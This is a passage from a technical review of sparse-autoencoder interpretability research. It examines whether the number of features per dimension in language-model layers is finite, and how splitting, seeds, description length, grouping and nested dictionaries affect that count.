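Much of the conflict comes from how the two losses enforce sparsity. An L1 penalty always favors merging. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at s and do not penalize activation strength. Once the dictionary has all M features, the error is zero and merging has no benefit. If the number of active latents allowed, k, is below s, merging helps again because it frees a slot for another latent, which fits the vanishing "a" latent. Each result can therefore be correct for its own loss. To choose between them for a real layer, a researcher would need to know s.

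The atomic theory also excludes endless splitting partly by assumption. The isometry condition applies to every dictionary it considers, not only to the true features. For two latents at strengths 1 and −1, the squared length of the difference is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and the condition requires it to be at least 2γ². So

cos θ ≤ 1 − γ²

With γ = 0.5, no two latents can have a cosine similarity above 0.75. This rules out near-duplicates, and only a finite number of latent directions this far apart fit into d dimensions. Tiling a circle with 32 latents, for example, gives neighbors a similarity of 0.98, which requires a γ of 0.14 or less.

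Sets of combinations can also break the condition, whatever the value of γ. In the dictionary with a latent for each pairing of three colors and three shapes, "red square" plus "blue circle" minus "red circle" minus "blue square" is exactly zero. The condition does not allow four latents to cancel like this when s is 2 or more. Ordinary training does not enforce the condition, so a trained dictionary can include all nine pairings. The theorems therefore cannot show that a real dictionary would stop splitting.

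Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, report that dictionaries learned in practice meet an approximate version of the condition, which covers only the groups of latents that are active on two actual inputs taken together. This makes the assumption more plausible at the widths people train, though it could still fail at much larger ones.

Richness is also a demanding assumption. With 100,000 features and 20 active at a time, it requires about 4 × 10⁸¹ combinations to be possible, including combinations of features that exclude each other, such as those for two different words at the same position.

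Two of Peng and colleagues' measurements help distinguish the theories. In the limit that Dorrell describes, a dictionary assigns each input to one latent, as a clustering method would, and its latents become more and more specific. Peng and colleagues compared their dictionaries with K-means, a standard clustering method. As the number of clusters grew, all the clusters shrank, whereas wider dictionaries kept a similar number of broad latents and added a long tail of rare ones. However, they call this evidence descriptive because K-means clusters must shrink on average. Each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a TopK dictionary has k active latents to distribute.

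The angles between related latents are stronger evidence. If latents kept splitting into finer pieces of the same feature, their directions should become more similar. But for the latents that best matched 23 prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. In the atomic account, it fell because the shared "a" component moved into its own latent. The comparison covers one letter in one model, and k also doubled between the two widths, so the increase in width may not have caused the drop.

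The two papers also seem to disagree about whether a dictionary can contain a parent and its child, but their results could both hold because they use different criteria. Dorrell proves that the best L1 dictionary cannot contain both a parent and a child that never activates without it, and found no such pairs in GPT-2 small. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from one Gemini dictionary, including "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns", but they required only that the parent be active on most of the child's inputs, at least 70% by a cautious estimate. A direct test would apply the same criterion to L1 and TopK dictionaries of the same layer.

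The widest dictionaries in these tests have 131,072 latents, or 43 times d for Gemini and 32 times d for Nemotron, which is modest compared with 293 times d for the widest *Gemma Scope* dictionary on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Embedding models may also differ from the inner layers of a language model, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as the natural next test. Because M is unknown, they use the latents of the widest dictionary as stand-ins for atomic features, and some of these could turn out to be molecules at a larger width.

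### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a layer has one correct list of features and dictionaries recover it, the random seed should not matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only about 30% of their latents. Peng and colleagues also compared seeds and found that agreement fell from 92% at 512 latents to 55% at 32,768.

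The atomic theory can explain this, because it guarantees only the most frequent features. A wide dictionary uses most of its latents on rarer features, and different runs can learn different ones. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the count depends on the latents the theory covers least. At 32,768 latents, a second seed matches 54.5% of the Gemini latents and all the wider dictionaries match 48.5%, so changing the width loses few latents beyond those a new seed would lose.

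These percentages depend on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activation patterns can disagree completely. Two latents that always activate together can have perpendicular directions, and two halves of a split feature can have the same direction but never activate together. Matching by direction would count those halves as one feature, and matching by activation would count them as two.

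Their alternative allows partial matches. They weight each latent by its energy, meaning its average squared activation, and find the best overall way to assign the energy of one dictionary's latents to the latents of another. An assignment is better if the two latents activate together in similar proportions. One latent's energy can go to several others, as it should after a split. In one pair of dictionaries for a tiny language model, 99% of the energy of a latent for words like "mom" and "dad" went to a single partner but made up only 55% of the partner's energy, a difference that a yes-or-no match would hide.

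Suvorikova and colleagues then compared dictionaries trained from five seeds on three small language models, at widths of 4 and 8 times d. The most energetic latents, which held half of the total energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the mismatch between seeds, while the weakest, which held only 10% of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. These weak latents barely affect the reconstruction loss, but each one adds as much to a count of latents as any other.

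Even if every run learns the same dictionary, that dictionary may not determine which latents are active on each input. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on some inputs. Any estimate of M that relies on how often features are active could therefore depend on the encoder.

### Agreement is not recovery

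Two runs can also agree and both be wrong. If absorption lowers the loss, every well-trained dictionary should show it, so a latent for "starts with S, except *short*" will match one in the next run. Agreement between runs shows that the data and the training objective favor a latent, but not that the network uses it.

Tests on synthetic data can check recovery directly, and the results are mixed. Peng and colleagues built data from 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active on each input, so the postulate held by design. With k = 8, about 94 to 96% of latents persisted across widths when judged by activation pattern at a stricter threshold of 0.8, well above the 60 to 66% on real embeddings. When k was far too small, far fewer latents persisted by this measure, even where their directions still matched.

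In Korznikov and colleagues' test, by contrast, most autoencoder designs recovered few or none of the planted features. That problem was probably much harder, because the compressed-sensing estimate s · log(M/s) was about as large as the number of dimensions. For Peng and colleagues' data, the estimate is only about 50, in 512 dimensions. Real layers could fall anywhere between these cases. With a million features and 100 active at a time, the estimate would be about 920, or 30% of Gemini's 3,072 dimensions.

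If every persistent latent were an atomic feature, their number would be a lower bound on M. For Gemini, the 4,096-latent dictionary had 2,974 persistent latents, or about one per dimension. The 32,768-latent dictionary had 15,881, or about five per dimension, and nothing suggests that the number would stop growing in a wider dictionary. The bound fails if the persistent latents include stable mixtures. Agreement between different models might help exclude mixtures peculiar to one network. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents with matching activations in the widest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. But the two dictionaries were trained with the same objective on nearly the same texts, which could have produced the same mixtures in both.

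## Rules that would make the count finite

Even if splitting never ends on its own, a researcher can adopt a rule that stops it and count the remaining latents. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem provides such a rule for an ideal layer, but it requires zero reconstruction error and the right sparsity level. Other proposals apply to the imperfect dictionaries used in practice. They differ in whether the count stops growing, which setting determines where it stops, and whether that setting reflects the network or only the method.

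### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code. Suppose one person wants to send a layer's activation vectors to another, up to an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once. Then, for each input, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. Naming one latent out of n takes log₂ n bits, and its strength takes B bits at the chosen precision. With k active latents, the cost per input is at most about

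k · (B + log₂ n)

The rule is to choose the dictionary that uses the fewest bits in total among those that reach the agreed error. Widening a dictionary usually lets k fall, which saves bits, but identifying each active latent then takes more bits. At some width the total should start to rise.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 small, using 7 bits per number:

| What the sender transmits | Active latents (k) | Dictionary width (n) | Bits per token |
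|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | None (768 coordinates) | None | 5,376 |
| The code from a published autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Their own figure for the last row, 13,993 bits, matches 7 times log₂ n, but the formula adds the two. The autoencoder still wins after the correction, but by much less. The comparison also unfairly favors the autoencoder, as they acknowledge, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two methods are exact.

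They tested the rule on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different widths and sparsity levels to about the same error on held-out images and calculated the description length of each. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Latents in wider and sparser dictionaries looked like whole digits from the dataset, and those in narrower ones looked like small fragments. Fixing the error in advance should also avoid the problem Bricken and colleagues had, where dense codes scored well because they reconstructed the data more accurately.

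For a language model, the cost may start to rise only at an enormous width. Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 gives the width needed for a loss of 0.30 at each sparsity level, and the formula above then gives the cost:

| Sparsity level (k) | Width needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 410,000 | 3,285 |
| 32 | 16 million | 989 |
| 8 | 77 billion | 345 |
| 2 | About 4 × 10²⁵ | 184 |
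| 1 | About 10⁷⁴ | 254 |

The lower rows extrapolate the law so far that the minimum at k = 2 means little. But the cost is still falling steeply at 16 million latents, the width of the largest autoencoder Gao and colleagues trained. On this layer, the rule would probably not have stopped the count at any practical width.

The table leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, because the sender transmits it only once and its share of the total shrinks as the dataset grows. Including those bits would limit the width. In GPT-2 small, each decoder direction has 768 weights, or 5,376 bits at the same precision. A latent that saves 20 bits each time it is active would need about 270 activations to offset that. The count would therefore be finite for any dataset, but it would grow with the amount of data because more latents could reach 270 activations.

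### When splitting shortens the description

Description length can also determine whether a dictionary should have a latent for a combination of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on/off features, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each, and both are active when the features occur together. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, so at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the one with three latents always has fewer active on average.

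To compare their costs, let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability p has happened:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If A and B each have probability p, and both occur together with probability q, the costs are

Two latents: 2H(p)

Three latents: 2H(p − q) + H(q)

For p = 10%, they compare as follows:

| How often A and B occur together (q) | Two latents | Three latents | Shorter description |
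|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits | Two latents |
| 2% | 0.938 bits | 0.946 bits | Two latents |
| 5% | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits | Three latents |

The extra latent becomes worthwhile when the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. The rule therefore prevents the autoencoder from composing independent features, such as colors and shapes, but allows a separate latent for a common combination.

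This decision depends on how often things occur together in the data and on the choice of code, not on what the network does with A and B. Each dictionary's latents can be worked out from the other's, so a code that described all the latents jointly would be equally long for both. The lengths differ only because the rule codes each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues want separate codes because people can't keep track of every interaction between latents and need to understand each one by itself. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but a network doesn't have to store its features in a form that meets it.

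The resulting dictionary depends on the code. For "animal" and "bird", an ordinary sparse dictionary tends to have one latent for birds and one for animals other than birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that if the sender reports whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is active, keeping the general "animal" latent always takes fewer bits than replacing it with one for non-bird animals.

### Penalty strength and the coastline problem

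*Superposition as Lossy Compression* raises the worry that a wider dictionary might always yield more features at a finer scale, just as a shorter ruler gives a longer coastline because it follows smaller bays. The paper tests whether a strong enough L1 penalty prevents this.

The experiment used small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task called multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a selector that names one group. The network must report whether the number of ones in that group is odd or even. The task has a limited number of meaningful features, so a count that keeps growing must include something else. The researchers trained dictionaries 0.5 to 16 times as wide as the layer (32 to 1,024 latents) at four penalty strengths.

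Their count is not the number of live latents. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over the dataset, and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten latents with equal shares count as ten, but two latents with shares of 90% and 10% count as only 1.38. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active, and the formula gave 5,600 effective features. Elsewhere the paper gives about 10,000 for the same layer, which suggests that the absolute figures are rough.

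At a penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionaries widened. At 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

A strong enough penalty stopped the growth, at least up to 1,024 latents. But the researchers expected a plateau only because they knew the task was simple. On a language model, growth at a weak penalty could come from splitting or from real features that a stronger penalty would suppress, and researchers could not tell which from the curves alone. The researchers also did not compare the height of the plateau with a known number of features.

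The formula makes a plateau more likely because it gives little weight to the rare features that wider dictionaries find. Suppose a layer has 10,000 effective features and a wider dictionary adds a latent with a millionth of the total activation. F rises by about 0.06, whereas a count of latents would rise by 1. Splitting common features still raises F, which makes a plateau less likely. If a latent with share p of the activation splits into two equal halves, F is multiplied by 2^p, so F would double if every latent split in two.

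The researchers recommend using the measure to compare networks, and only under identical dictionary settings, because changing the settings shifts all the counts. They describe the result as a proxy for a representation's complexity, not a literal feature count. A separate check supports this use. In 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features through five neurons, the autoencoder-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. Even a comparison assumes that the dictionaries make similar errors on both networks, which may not be true if one network has more curved features or more rare ones.

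They make a partial exception for networks that reverse or sort short sequences. The measure gave 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When the researchers compressed these networks into fewer dimensions, the count fell with the number of dimensions, and performance soon collapsed. The collapse is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on any dictionary. But these networks had at most one feature per dimension, so the absolute count looks most trustworthy when there is no superposition.

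### Effect on the network's output

A dictionary trained for reconstruction devotes latents to whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions. They put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model, ran the remaining layers, and penalized the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, which is zero when they are identical. They kept a sparsity penalty in the loss, and one version of the method also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals.

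They trained all three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 latents, or 60 times d. For the layer they studied most closely, they compared dictionaries that damaged the model's predictions by a similar amount:

| Training goal | Active latents per token | Live latents | Live latents per dimension | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the layer | 69 | 26,000 | 34 | 0.145 |
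| Match the output | 28 | 22,000 | 29 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 20 | 0.125 |

Counting live latents in the same layer of the same model would give 34 features per dimension with the usual method and 20 with the one that matches the output and later layers.

The most extreme difference was in a later layer. When Braun and colleagues plotted the latents so that similar directions lay close together, one region contained 593 latents from the reconstruction-trained dictionary and only 2 from the dictionary trained to match the output and later layers. The 593 had no common topic, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

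To test whether GPT-2 uses this direction, they replaced each activation's component along it with the component from a different, randomly chosen input. They did this at every position except the first, where the component is unusually large. The predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. Reconstruction training had rewarded the dictionary for tracking a quantity that hardly affects the output. This doesn't make all 593 latents useless, since some were interpretable and each latent's direction has other components.

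Training on the output can also produce more latents. In the layer from the table, another region had 48 latents from the dictionary trained to match the output and later layers, and 2 from the one trained on reconstruction. Most of these latents responded to the marker between documents. Braun and colleagues chose regions partly because most of their latents came from one kind of dictionary, so neither 593 to 2 nor 48 to 2 is typical.

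This approach comes closer than the others to describing the network, because GPT-2's own later layers determine what counts, but it still doesn't give a single number. Widening the initial dictionary increased the number of live latents, even beyond about 60 times d, where the trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss stopped improving. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of live latents without much harm to that trade-off. The count also depends on the definition of a live latent. Braun and colleagues required one activation in 500,000 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used a sample of 10 million. A latent that activates on one token in 2 million has a 22% chance of counting as live in the smaller sample and a 99% chance in the larger one.

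Matching the output alone also doesn't determine a unique dictionary. Braun and colleagues found that two dictionaries trained this way from different random seeds had quite different latents, and that activations in later layers were far from the originals. Different sets of directions can apparently lead GPT-2 to the same predictions through different activations in later layers. Requiring those activations to match the originals made the latents much more consistent between seeds.

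Finally, M includes every stored feature, but a dictionary trained on outputs finds those that affect predictions on the training text. Its count could therefore miss a feature that matters only for text the researcher didn't include.

### Counting groups of latents

If features can have several dimensions, counting subspaces may make more sense than counting directions. Dalili and Mahdavi train a grouped autoencoder, which divides its latents into groups of equal width and, for each input, activates only the whole groups that respond most strongly. Latents in an active group can take any values, including negative ones, so a group of two can represent every point on a circle. This avoids the covering bound, under which the number of latents grows as the permitted error shrinks. For a single feature that fills a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best dictionary uses one group.

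In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of the ordinary dictionary met the month-name test, compared with 8 groups. One group contained the full circle of months in order.

Comparing 77 latents with 8 groups overstates the difference, because each group has 8 decoder directions, for a total of 64. The ordinary dictionary has 65,536 latents and the grouped one has 4,096 groups, so the month units make up 0.12% of the first and 0.20% of the second. The dictionaries also differed in sparsity (an average of 285 active latents against 80) and training length (1 billion tokens against 500 million).

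Interventions give better evidence that a group corresponds to something Mistral uses. Dalili and Mahdavi gave it prompts containing a sentence that names a month, followed by the same sentence cut off just before the month. Mistral gave month names a total probability of 86%. Removing the activation's component in the main month group's subspace lowered this to 41%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Since 41% is still high, Mistral evidently represents the month in other directions too.

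Grouping makes reconstruction worse. Dalili and Mahdavi measured this on GPT-2 with dictionaries matched in total size, sparsity and training data. They scored how well GPT-2's predictions were preserved when the reconstruction replaced a layer's activations, from 0% for setting the layer to zero to 100% for the original activations. The grouped dictionary scored 98.7% and the ordinary ones scored 99.6 to 99.7%, so the grouped dictionary's shortfall from 100% was three to four times as large.

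The group count depends on group width, which the researcher chooses. In a synthetic test, features with 16 dimensions used an average of 1.2 groups when each group had 16 latents and 2.1 when each had 8. These averages are close to the minimums of one and two, so grouping largely prevents tiling when the groups are wide enough. But on GPT-2, no width was best for every kind of feature. With 30 active latents in total, narrowing the groups from 6 latents to 2 reduced absorption for first letters from 14.9% to 7.7%, but increased it for families such as months and countries from 7.9% to 19.3%.

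Dalili and Mahdavi added a penalty that should make a group use only as many dimensions as its feature needs. In another synthetic test, groups of width 10 that matched one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it. For eight-dimensional features, the number fell from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty helps, but we still can't tell what kind of feature a group holds from the number of dimensions it uses.

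Wide groups can also merge features. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region of the group's six dimensions. This could be one feature for time expressions or four that share a group. Under Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature, which rules out combining values that never occur together, there would probably be four, since a word is rarely a day and a season at once. The group count would then be too low.

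If every group were a feature, the Mistral dictionary would give one feature per dimension, because it has 4,096 groups and the layer has 4,096 dimensions. But Dalili and Mahdavi chose the number of groups before training, so they set this ratio in advance, just as one sets the expansion factor of an ordinary dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address the loss of general latents. The latents have a fixed order, and the training loss sums the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, each made up of the first latents in that order, up to a set size. Bussmann and colleagues used this design to reduce splitting and absorption on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

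The smallest of the nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the input with only its own 2,048 latents, so general latents are the most useful there. If "starts with S" stopped activating on "short" because a later latent covered that word, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "short" less accurately, and the training loss includes that error. This lets later latents specialize without creating gaps in earlier ones. In a test with 20 known features arranged in a tree, a nested dictionary of 20 latents recovered the features with little overlap, while in an ordinary dictionary of the same size, more specific latents absorbed the general features.

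With about 40 active latents per token, the nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations, slightly less than the ordinary one's 72%. It took about 50% longer to train.

This method does not make the count finite. Bussmann and colleagues present it as a way to train arbitrarily large dictionaries without losing general latents. A researcher could count the latents in the smallest dictionary as general features and the rest as specific ones, but the boundary would be at 2,048 only because Bussmann and colleagues chose the nested sizes by hand.

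The benefit may also be less general than the Gemma results suggest. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained nested dictionaries on GPT-2, they measured how often all of a letter's main latents were inactive and another latent carried the letter:

| Active latents per token | Nested dictionary | TopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19% | 22% |
| 120 | 35% | 23% |
| 240 | 47% | 18% |

The nested dictionary did slightly better at 60 active latents and much worse at 240. The two papers used different models and different versions of the absorption test, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they mean a researcher can't assume a nested dictionary has kept its general latents.

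### What a reported ratio would have to include

Since each rule depends on a choice that the researcher makes, a figure for features per dimension needs those choices alongside it. Besides the layer and its dimension d, it needs at least five:

- **The loss target.** This includes how the researcher measured the loss, since equal reconstruction errors can damage a model's predictions by different amounts.
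- **The sparsity level.** The same loss target takes far fewer latents when more of them may be active on each token.
- **The data.** The text determines which features are common enough to earn a latent. The number of training tokens matters as well, and so does the size of the sample used to decide which latents are dead.
- **The type of dictionary.** The training goal alone can change the number of live latents considerably. For grouped and nested dictionaries, the group width or the nested sizes belong in the report too.
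- **The matching rule.** A count depends on whether near-duplicates, tiles of one curve and latents that another random seed doesn't reproduce each count as separate features. A threshold such as a cosine similarity of 0.7 is part of the rule.

A complete statement for one layer could read as follows. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with d = 3,584, *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with about 60 active latents per token need about 135,000 latents, or 38 per dimension, to reach a fraction of variance unexplained of 0.25. This figure excludes the first 200 tokens of each passage and counts every latent, including dead ones and near-duplicates. With a target of 0.20 and everything else unchanged, the fitted curve gives 4,600 latents per dimension.
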